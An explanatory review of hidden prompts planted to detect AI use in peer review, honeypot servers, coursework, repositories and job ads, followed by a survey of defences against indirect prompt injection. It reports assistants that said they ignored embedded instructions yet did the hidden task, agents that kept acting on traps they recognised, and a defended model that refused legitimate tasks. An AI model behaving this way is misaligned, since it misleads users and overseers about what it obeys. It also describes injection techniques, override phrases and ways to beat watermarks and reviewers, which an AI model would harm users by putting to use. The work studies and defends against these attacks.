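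If the instruction worked more than 80% of the time, models failing to follow it cannot explain most of the gap. A better explanation is that many reviewers used models in ways that did not put a requested phrase in the review. Among all reviewers who reported using a model, 74% had used it to edit or polish their own writing, which does not require uploading the paper. Two-thirds had used it to understand the paper, which does not require copying its output into the review. The test catches reviewers who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the review, which Agarwal and colleagues consider among the most egregious and careless uses.

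The organisers ran the same test on about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. It flagged 2.9% of them, and the conference took no action. In the survey, 16% of reviewers under that policy said they had used a model to draft an outline or part of a review, which the policy prohibited. This again suggests that the test misses many prohibited uses, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of reviews and the second is a share of reviewers.

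Several survey respondents praised the hidden prompts but considered them "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could work around them. Some people felt that rules nobody can enforce mainly punish honest reviewers. A common proposal was for conferences to provide an approved language model and log how reviewers use it.

It is also unclear how much the ban affects which papers are accepted. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors had accepted either policy and randomly moved 10% of them to the conservative policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. Many reviewers broke the rules, so this experiment measures the effect of the policy, not of AI-written reviews. Authors may also want a ban for other reasons, such as keeping unpublished work private.

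### NeurIPS 2026 and the objections about trust

Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts a few months later. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) mistakenly calls it a neuroscience conference. The conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with any language model except one the conference provides, and allows that model only for certain papers.

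The provided model is part of an experiment that NeurIPS (2026) describes separately. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns a consenting reviewer to work without AI, with a model and minimal guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. It logs all exchanges between the reviewer and the model, so the organisers can see this AI use without a hidden prompt, but the logs don't cover other chatbots.

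Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who was reviewing for NeurIPS, objected that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve peer review's larger problems. She said people blame reviewers too much because they are the most visible point of failure.

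Nihar Shah, a co-author of the 2025 method who led the effort at ICML, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and had caught hundreds of reviewers breaking the rules. Shah also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. This is Shah's own impression, but the survey comments suggest that at least some reviewers agreed. The reply answers Atito better than it answers Auer, because a trap can catch hundreds of people and still make the others feel like suspects. At ICML, though, those others had at least agreed to the rule in advance.

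Hidden prompts can also lead reviewers to wrongly suspect authors. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden prompts visible. When he found one in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted it, so he flagged the paper and initially rejected it. He withdrew the flag after he found a hidden prompt in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing the prompts on Reddit. He suspects that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

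The family-wise error rate concerns false accusations against reviewers, so it does not cover this kind, which is made against authors. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but it can correct only those who get in touch. ICML (2026) took a safer approach by telling its reviewers to report any suspected prompt injection and review the rest of the paper as normal.

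It is also unclear whether NeurIPS has the same protection against chance matches as ICML. The Transmitter's example of a phrase is "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Rao and colleagues' method allows common phrases as long as the organisers draw them at random from a large enough list. But Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the reviewers' copy of her own submission. If the phrases in it were also the same, no random draw protected a reviewer who happened to use them. Shah shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, so the wording may have varied in ways the article does not describe. The committee declined to give details, saying that this would make the prompts less effective.

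As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how many reviewers NeurIPS caught.

### Authors who ask for favourable reviews

Authors were hiding prompts in papers before ICML did. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, and a December 2024 paper by Rui Ye and colleagues. According to the blog post, both meant to expose a weakness in AI peer review, not exploit it. But TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review* describes Lorraine's post as a suggestion that authors use such prompts to avoid bad reviews from language models. Other authors did use them, and the journal *Nature* found 18 preprints with hidden prompts.

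Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a request for a favourable review in a biomechanics preprint. The request was in a text box inside a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal's version didn't include the text box, but the publisher still retracted the paper in November 2026.

Some authors have said they were only trying to catch lazy reviewers. Nair, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, describes an analysis by Zhicheng Lin that rejects this defence. A prompt meant only to expose AI use would make a neutral request, but the prompts Lin found consistently favoured the author.

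ICML also distinguishes between hidden prompts that try to influence a review and those that only detect AI use. In a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the conference called it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt intended to win a favourable review. It argued that its ban on AI reviewing did not excuse such prompts, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though reviewers may not accept one. It considered prompts that only detect AI use acceptable. In 2026 ICML again banned prompt injection by authors, and on 14 February, two days into the reviewing period, it added that it would not penalise papers whose prompts are only meant to detect AI use. The NeurIPS handbook prohibits authors' "attempts at prompt injections" and does not mention an exception for detection.

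*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, suggests that detection prompts may be the most ethical defence against AI-written reviews. But both the post's writer and an author interviewed in it, who had hidden a prompt, thought that conferences should tackle the cause by supporting reviewers better and giving them stronger reasons to review well.

A person can apply ICML's rule easily, because a hidden prompt that asks for a high score helps the author and one that asks for a set phrase does not. Software that strips out all hidden text would remove both. ICML planned to screen submissions with prompt-injection detectors, and then put its own injections into the papers it sent to reviewers. A reviewer who ran a similar detector would have found them.

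Hidden requests for praise can work on current models. Nair cites a 2025 test on 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS in which injected instructions reliably changed GPT-5-mini's ratings. However, a model that detects such a request may lower the score.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) raised scores by rewording only the abstract, without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection. It raised scores by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewriting took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a ten-page paper.

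Searching for hidden text would not find such a change, and it is hard to tell from ordinary editing. NeurIPS calls the practice a "gray zone" in its handbook and warns reviewers who use its approved model that authors may have written their papers to get a favorable response from it.

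## Hidden prompts in honeypot servers, coursework and online forms

Conference organisers know who their reviewers are and can read a suspicious review before they punish anyone. Other people who plant detection prompts often know much less about who responds. A server operator sees commands from an unfamiliar address, and an employer sees an application from a stranger. They may not be able to tell an agent from a person who happened to read the hidden text.

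### A decoy server with two tests

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner leaves easy to break into, to watch what intruders do. In October 2024 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, introduced one designed to catch AI agents that hack on their own. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe adapting Cowrie, a program that imitates a server accepting remote logins. They ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries, used domain names that suggested sensitive systems, and listed the servers on search engines popular with hackers.

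The researchers put instructions for language models in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. In one example from Palisade Research, the server displays a message saying that the password is the name of the first US president. An ordinary hacking script runs through fixed steps, so it cannot work out the answer. Both a language model and a human intruder who reads the message can.

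The second test therefore measures how quickly the visitor responds. In trials with agents running on GPT-4o, the average gap between commands was 1.2 seconds, and the agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A person needs several seconds to read, think and type. Timing alone is not enough, because ordinary scripts are even faster than agents, averaging 0.67 seconds on the live servers. The instruction test rules out those scripts, so the researchers count a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it passes both tests.

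In about three months, Reworr and Volkov recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. By December 2025 the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, of which three had passed both tests. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, three of which accounted for ten detections, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

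Both tests sometimes give wrong results. One visitor followed the planted instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person who had played along, though it could have been a slow agent. Another visitor passed both tests with a median gap of 1.72 seconds, at the edge of the range they had measured for GPT-4o. An agent whose model reasons at length before each command could easily be slower, and an attacker could also add delays on purpose. Palisade responds that delays make mass hacking less efficient and that a slow agent would still appear on the dashboard as a potential agent.

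Agents that ignore the instruction are a more serious problem, because they don't appear on the dashboard. Before deployment, the researchers tried two wordings on two agent designs. Text presented as an important message worked every time on both designs. A command to ignore previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one design and 6% on the other. The number of agents a honeypot finds therefore depends heavily on the instruction's wording and on the model behind the attack. The true number of agents could be lower or higher than 14, since some of the 14 may be people and other agents may have gone undetected.

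Reworr has since worked on a method that does not need the agent to obey a planted command. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents have become better at detecting and rejecting such commands. The method uses decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as access keys, but first require the agent to provide information. For example, the agent has to name its model while connecting and write a short record of the change it is making. If the name looks unreliable, a classifier compares the writing with samples from known models.

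This identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped identify them. But choosing among 15 known models is a different task from distinguishing an agent from a person, and the attackers were the researchers' own agents.

### Decoys that need no planted command

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, had already shown that most defences of this kind can work without prompt injection. Their "cloaks" hide or misdescribe valuable parts of a system, for instance with a false note that every known flaw has been fixed. Their "honey" is bait for language models, including fake passwords that a person and a model will copy differently, so that a login attempt reveals which of them copied it. Their "traps" keep an agent in a loop, give it many useless leads or trigger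 its safety training so that it refuses to continue. The paper also describes a counterattack, in which planted text leads the agent to compromise its own operator's computer.

Only one of the 15 techniques requires prompt injection. Most of the others give the agent false information to lead it to the wrong conclusion. When the researchers reworded their decoys as injected commands, a few became more effective, but most became less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation and refused to comply.

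They tested the full defence on 11 practice machines built for hacking competitions. The attacker was PentestGPT, an agent for security testing, running on GPT-4o. It attacked each machine three times with ten decoys in place and three times without. It never broke in with the decoys in place, so the paper gives the defence a 100% success rate. However, it also failed to break into four of the 11 machines without decoys, so the defence can have made the difference on at most seven.

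An attacker can warn its agent about decoys, but the agent may then reject harmless content too. When the researchers described the tricks in the agent's instructions, the share of decoys that worked fell from 84% to 1%. The agent also rejected 94% of harmless content, which left it useless for hacking. This is over-defence again, but here it harms the attacker. A combination of several filters did better. It rejected a quarter of harmless content, and 14% of decoys still worked. Even at that rate, ten decoys would have a 78% chance of fooling the agent at least once, if each works independently.

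A smaller experiment suggests that decoys are better at exposing attackers than at stopping them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) used ordinary fake credentials with no hidden instructions. In an early run, the attacking agent ignored every decoy because a real access key was exposed elsewhere on the server. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, which stole the records in all 20 sessions with a real key exposed and in none of the 20 with the leak closed. In the last 20, a fake key replaced the real one, and the agent again stole nothing. The fake key therefore added no protection beyond closing the leak, but it exposed the attacker in 19 of those sessions.

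### Watermarks in assignments

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* describes how a teacher can detect when a student pastes an entire assignment into a chatbot and submits the reply unchanged. The teacher adds an instruction to the assignment in characters that common fonts do not display, and the student copies it along with the visible text. By default, the instruction tells the model to begin its reply with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed code. The teacher then searches the submissions for the code. The teacher needs no control over the chatbot, but the method assumes that the student doesn't clean up the text before pasting it.

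The researchers gave each model four assignments, three times each, and finished by the end of July 2026. Claude 3 to 4, the GPT-4 family, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and the largest Qwen3 model included the code every time. DeepSeek V3 and Mistral's Codestral included it in fewer than half of the runs. GPT-5, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and 4, and Mistral's Large and Medium models never did. These ratings also draw on companies' statements and other people's tests, so they are less exact than twelve runs per model would suggest.

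Most of the models that never included the code probably never received the instruction. OpenAI appears to filter out the invisible characters, and the software that converts text into tokens for the Llama and Mistral models drops them. Qwen2.5 received the instruction but did not follow it. The teacher can't tell these cases apart, because each produces a reply without the code.

In August 2026 the researchers tested whether a student could change the result by typing a short request around the assignment. The table shows how many runs still produced the code.

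| What the student does | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the assignment alone | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tells the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Has the model restate the assignment, then pastes that into a new chat | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Asks for the answer with no extra lines | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

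A student who suspects a trap can usually remove the code with one sentence. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, even a student with no suspicions could remove it by asking for a clean answer. The researchers also urge teachers to announce that they may check for AI use. They concede that this gives students a reason to be suspicious, but they expect it to deter more cheating than the code catches. They have not tested this in a classroom, so nobody knows what share of cheating students the code would catch.

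Claude Opus 5 instead told the user that the message contained instructions in hidden characters, summarised them, and said it had not followed them. In a classroom, this warning would go to the student the teacher is trying to catch.

A missing code therefore doesn't prove that the student did the work. The student may have retyped the assignment, used a chatbot that drops the characters, or deleted the last line of the reply. A submission that contains the code is strong evidence that a model read the assignment, since nobody is likely to type the code by accident, but the researchers still advise against treating it as a finding of misconduct.

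### The sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

The watermark is a request for something that doesn't belong in a student's work. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) compared such requests with one that looked like part of the assignment. He made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version had extra text in the PDF's text layer, the machine-readable copy that software extracts. This text included a sixth algebra problem, a request for an AI solver to identify its maker and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*.

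Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Neither added a sixth answer to the ordinary quiz. Both solved the hidden problem in the altered quiz and mentioned that it was not on the visible page. Codex solved it even though it wrote that it was treating embedded notes for AI as "document content, not instructions". Neither assistant visibly complied with the other hidden requests.

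With one run for each assistant and version, the trial can't show how often this happens. If assistants solved such a problem only a third of the time, both would still solve it in one trial out of nine. Howard also couldn't see how either assistant processed the PDF. But the trial shows that an assistant can notice a passage is hidden, say it won't take instructions from such text, and still do the work the passage adds. The ordinary quiz rules out that the assistants would have invented a sixth problem without the hidden text.

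Hacking agents provide some support for this. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

The assistants may have solved the problem because it looked like homework, and declined the other requests because they looked like commands to an AI. If so, a teacher might catch more pasted assignments by adding an extra question than by adding a coded phrase. An attacker could exploit the same tendency, as the scam page that Zscaler tested may have done.

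### Repositories, websites and job applications

Many open-source projects now receive contributions from agents, often more than their maintainers can review. In Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular GitHub list of tools for AI agents, describes adding a note to the project's contributor guide. In the note, the maintainer promised faster treatment to automated agents that put three robot emojis in the title of their contribution. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new contributions had the emojis.

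The maintainer estimated that another eight came from agents that hadn't followed the note. That would mean 29 of the 40 came from agents, and about 72% of those followed the note. The estimate is one person's judgement. The note was also visible to people, so a human contributor could have added the emojis to jump the queue.

A month later the number had passed 400, according to *Add self-disclosure for AI bots* (StarryWorm, 2026), which proposed something similar for the game engine Godot. Godot's version is a hidden comment that asks agents to disclose themselves without promising them anything. One maintainer asked whether a deceptive trap works better than an honest request, and nobody in the discussion knew of a comparison. Others worried about lying to newcomers who might read the text. The maintainers accepted the honest version in April 2026, before they had any results of their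 own.

Such requests are rare on GitHub as a whole. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found 345 defensive hidden instructions among about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments. Of the defensive instructions that its researchers collected directly, about a third asked agents to identify themselves, and 4% were traps. The researchers didn't count agents' responses, so their figures can't show how well the requests work.

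The researchers tested five models against the 43 attacks they had found. One small model carried out 19% of the attacks, but none after they removed HTML comments from the text. The same filter would also delete Godot's request, which is in an HTML comment.

Results from ordinary websites are harder to interpret. For 11 days in April 2026, *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) tested invisible instructions on a personal website. The instructions told agents to visit a particular address and include their own name. Of 48 outside requests to that address, 11 included the code identifying the instruction, but none of those 11 also gave a real name. OpenAI's crawler sent either a blank or the literal placeholder where its name should have been. The write-up counts this as partial obedience, but a crawler that follows every address it finds in a page would do the same. The test ended early because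 someone reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a policy violation.

Job applicants and employers can both plant hidden instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites a study that found injections in about 1% of résumés, probably aimed at employers' screening software. Khodayari and colleagues found that employers also plant detection prompts in job adverts, but their survey did not cover the applications those adverts received.

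### What a mistake costs

Detection mistakes on a honeypot do little harm because no honest visitor has a reason to log in to one. The worst outcome is usually that the operator records a human intruder as a machine, and the operator can block either without harming anyone.

Decoys inside a working system are riskier, because legitimate agents may find them too. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, an authorized agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. This happened only once, with a small model, but it undermines the usual assumption that only intruders touch a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible blocks. The ones in the experiment lasted 15 minutes.

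A student has more to lose from a false accusation. Drawing a random phrase for each paper protects peer reviewers who might otherwise use the hidden phrase by chance, but it can't protect someone who receives the hidden instruction along with the visible text. Howard points out that assistive technologies use the text extracted from a PDF. A blind student whose screen reader read the text layer of the altered quiz might hear six problems and solve all six. A teacher who took the sixth answer as proof of AI use would accuse an honest student. The coursework researchers' advice to begin with a conversation would help, because the student could explain where the sixth problem came from.

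A job applicant may never get that conversation, because an employer can discard every application that contains the phrase and never say why. Some applicants might have included the phrase because a screen reader read the hidden line aloud and they took it for one of the employer's instructions. Others might use an agent to fill in forms because a disability makes typing difficult. The phrase would then correctly indicate that a machine wrote the text, but the employer could be wrong to conclude that the applicant wasn't serious. None of these studies measured how often either happens.

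Clear wording prevents some of these mistakes. The job advert that Khodayari and colleagues found told human applicants to ignore the line about bots, so a person who heard it would know to disregard it. But wording that openly addresses AI tools is easier for a model to recognise as an outsider's instruction, as the assistants in Howard's trial may have done.

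## How defences try to stop agents obeying embedded commands

People who plant detection prompts rely on agents obeying strangers, which the companies that build agents are trying to prevent. Their defences differ mainly in when they intervene, as one example can show. A user tells an agent to "pay the December bill in this file". The file contains an electricity bill for $120, with the supplier's account number and a request to pay by the end of the month. Someone with access to the folder has added a line asking for $2,000 to go to a different account.

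Without a defence, the program adds the file's text to the prompt, the model proposes a payment, and the program makes it. The supplier and the outsider are both third parties asking for money, so a defence has to block the outsider's request without blocking the supplier's.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into four families: prompting, filtering, training and system-level controls. The table splits system-level controls in two, because some act before the agent reads the file and others act when it tries to pay.

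| Defence | When it acts | What it assumes about legitimate content |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | As the model reads the file | The model can use the content without obeying it |
| Filtering | After the program reads the file, before the model does | It doesn't look like an attack, or it fits the task |
| Training | Before anyone uses the model | It contains no instructions the model needs to follow |
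| Planning | Before the agent reads the file | It won't call for actions that the request didn't imply |
| Authorisation | Between the proposed payment and the real one | The user's request can justify any action it leads to |

### Reminders and marks in the prompt

The simplest defences change only the prompt. In prompt sandwiching, the program repeats the user's request after every tool result. The model reads the bill and the outsider's line, and then reads "pay the December bill in this file" again. This makes the user's goal the most recent instruction but doesn't identify the supplier's account. Debenedetti and colleagues considered it a reasonable defence against their own fixed attack, but doubted that it would withstand an adaptive one, because the planted text can include an instruction to disregard later ones.

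Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, mark the untrusted text itself. They describe three methods:

- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the file's text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with an unusual character, so that "amount due" becomes "amount^due".
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a format such as base64, which looks like random letters but which a capable model can read.

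In each case the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model never to obey anything inside it. An attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them. Datamarking is harder to imitate because the mark runs through the whole text. The developer can also choose a character that ordinary text never contains and strip it from incoming files. Encoding worked best against attacks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when it decoded the text. In a bill, one wrong digit in the account number could send the payment to the wrong account. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

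Spotlighting may work mainly by breaking up the tokens in an attack's trigger phrases, rather than by giving the model a continuous signal of where the text came from, as its designers intended. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found this for a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. The finding fits the experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which a passage's style affected the model far more than the tags around it. If spotlighting does work this way, a planted line that reads like part of the bill might still get through.

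Even a model that obeyed the developer perfectly wouldn't know which account to pay. The user has already asked for a payment, so the model needs only a recipient and an amount from the file. The outsider's line supplies both, so the model could pick the wrong account number without following any instructions from the file.

### Filters that discard or clean the file

A filter inspects the file's text before the model sees it. The fastest filters are small classifiers that label a passage as safe or as an injection. ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are all classifiers based on DeBERTa, a compact language model. Debenedetti and colleagues had ProtectAI's detector check every tool result an agent received, and the program aborted the task if the detector flagged anything. Aborting the task over the December file would save the $2,000 but leave the bill unpaid.

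Classifiers learn from examples of attacks and ordinary text, and they can come to rely on individual words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave ProtectAI's detector a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector labelled it an injection, with most of its attention on the word "ignore". A bill that says "please ignore this notice if you have already paid" could cause the same mistake.

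To measure the problem, Li and Liu chose 113 words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, then had a model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. None of the open-source classifiers they tested, including the first version of Prompt Guard, classified more than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They then built a classifier, InjecGuard, which they later renamed PIGuard. After its initial training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless samples containing the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. This makes the classifier less likely to flag text because of a single word. But if its only input is the file, it can't determine which payment the user meant.

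A general-purpose language model can take the user's request into account when it checks text for injected instructions. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has such a model copy out any injected instruction it finds. The program then finds the copied words in the file, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent receives the rest of the bill and can still pay it.

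The guard also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker might fool it too. But Shi and colleagues found that a model can do much better as a guard than as an agent. As a guard, GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results, while attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 55% of the time. The guard's job is probably easier because it only has to detect that an instruction doesn't belong.

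An attacker can make an injection harder to detect by writing something that seems to belong, such as a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) argues that PromptArmor can miss injections that fit the surrounding text.

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses context in a similar way for web pages. The system first extracts the parts of a page where attackers tend to insert content, such as forms, comments and pop-ups. A language model then judges whether each part is consistent with the rest of the page. For example, it checks for a second form that asks for details the page already collects, or for wording that pressures the reader. This could expose a strange pop-up on the supplier's website, but a false account number would seem consistent with the rest of a bill.

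*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) extracts the data the agent needs instead of trying to detect the attack. When the agent decides to read the file, a model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. For the bill, that might be a payee, an account number and a plausible amount. The model then extracts only those items, leaving out any sentence addressed to the agent. However, the outsider's account number also matches the specification, so the model still has to choose between two valid numbers.

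Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the whole text. For these, Yu and colleagues show the text to a model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, they treat the text as safe. Otherwise, they either reject the text or have the model remove the words that triggered the call. This method might remove the supplier's request for payment from the bill along with the outsider's.

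### Training the model to prefer the user's instructions

Training changes how the model responds to the file, with no extra step when the agent runs. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and then anything in a tool result. A lower-ranked instruction can still be worth following if it is what they call aligned, meaning that it serves the same goal as the instructions above it. They call it misaligned if it conflicts with those instructions or has nothing to do with them. In one of their examples, a user asks for a basketball score, and a line on a web page telling readers to click for that score counts as aligned.

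"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes different training data for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" were split into pieces and placed at different ranks, and the model was trained to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, the model was trained to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen them.

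By these definitions, the supplier's request is aligned and the outsider's is misaligned. But for simplicity, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction encountered during browsing or tool use as misaligned. They trained one model to write instructions that would confuse another, inserted these into search results, and trained the other model to answer as if they were absent. They acknowledge that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful, but this part of the training gave their model no practice at following helpful instructions in tool results.

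A ranking also requires the model to know where each piece of text came from. An attacker can write text that looks like the end of one message and the start of another. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a conventional program that uses reserved tokens to separate the instruction from the data. The program deletes anything in the data that could produce those tokens. Because a deletion can join the text on either side into a new match, the program repeats the process until nothing changes. This resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, except that the model still has to learn to respect the separation.

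To teach it, they started with ordinary training examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good response. They left half of them unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they first added a fake response, so that the original task would seem finished, and then a new instruction. (Examples with no data stayed as they were.) The correct response was always the answer to the original instruction. Training minimised this loss, where x is the whole input and y_w is the correct response:

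L = −log p(y_w | x)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct response, but it doesn't directly penalise bad responses. A model can produce so many responses that making the correct one more likely may have little effect on the probability of a particular bad one.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore train on pairs of responses. Each example has three parts:

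- **x** is the input, consisting of an instruction and some data with a second instruction planted in it.
- **y_w** is the desirable response, which answers the original instruction.
- **y_l** is the undesirable response, which answers the planted one.

In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, the data specifies that it should determine whether a number is prime, and the planted text is a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The desirable response is the function, and the undesirable one is a statement that dinosaurs are extinct. For the December bill, the desirable response would be to pay the supplier and the undesirable one would be to pay the outsider, though the training data consists of general questions and tasks. The planted instruction and its response both come from another example in the dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or rate answers by hand.

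The loss is a standard one called direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Its terms are as follows:

- **π_θ(y | x)** is the probability that the current model assigns to response y, given input x.
- **π_ref(y | x)** is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same response.
- **The logarithm of their ratio** is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
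- **β** controls how strongly these changes affect the loss. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- **σ** is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The closer the result is to 1, the smaller the loss.

The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the desirable response twice as likely and the undesirable one a hundredth as likely. The logarithms are then about 0.69 and −4.61. Their difference is 5.30, and multiplying it by β gives 0.53. The sigmoid of 0.53 is about 0.63, so the loss falls to about 0.46. Most of that improvement comes from making the undesirable response less likely, which StruQ's loss doesn't directly reward.

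A simpler loss could reward one response and penalise the other without comparing the model to a frozen copy of the original, but a model trained this way tends to write incoherently. The comparison discourages large changes. In a test on a small Llama model, StruQ reduced the average log-probability of the undesirable response to about −140. SecAlign reduced it to about −300 without making the desirable response less likely.

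However, the formula does not account for who wrote an instruction, so the model can reduce the loss with any rule that separates the two responses, including a bad one. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model learned such a rule. SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, that request came last, and the model returned an empty reply. It could fail on the December bill in the same way, before opening the file.

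The researchers fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data, which raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also had the original model write both responses. SecAlign had taken them from an older dataset, so its training partly taught the model to imitate another model's style.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and weights the training loss by the severity of each violation. A tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules, for example, is more serious than a conflict between two low-ranked instructions.

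All of these methods make the model less likely to propose the $2,000 payment. If it proposes the payment anyway, training does nothing to stop the program from making it.

### Planning before the agent reads the file

System-level defences limit what the agent can do even if an attacker fools its model. The simplest is tool filtering, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of their emails. The model selects only the tool for reading emails, so a planted instruction can't make the agent send any.

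Tool filtering doesn't help with the December bill, because the agent needs the payment tool to pay the supplier and the outsider needs only that same tool. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. The method also fails if the agent can't determine in advance which tools it will need. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, a planted instruction could tell the agent to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

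CaMeL, a 2025 design, fixes the sequence of actions as well as the tools. Li and colleagues write in *AgentDyn* that it translates the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside content. For the bill, the program would read the file, find the payee and amount, and make one payment. A privileged model plans these steps from the request alone. A quarantined model reads the file, and it can return an account number but can't add a second payment to the program.

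CaMeL also tracks data as it moves through the program. Its interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter could use these tags to stop the agent from sending a private document to a stranger, even if the plan includes sending documents.

The outsider can still try to change the details of the one planned payment. Debenedetti and colleagues illustrated this general limit of isolation with a hotel listing that contains a hidden instruction to recommend that hotel. The agent takes no unplanned action, but the user gets a bad recommendation. Similarly, the outsider's line might lead the quarantined model to return the wrong account number. The tags would show that this number came from the file, but that wouldn't distinguish it from the supplier's number, which came from there too.

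A fixed program also works only if all the necessary steps are clear from the request. Li and colleagues use almost the same task as an example where they are, since it's clear that the agent must read a file and then send money. But if the bill included an instruction to log in to the supplier's website to see the amount, the program would have no step for doing so.

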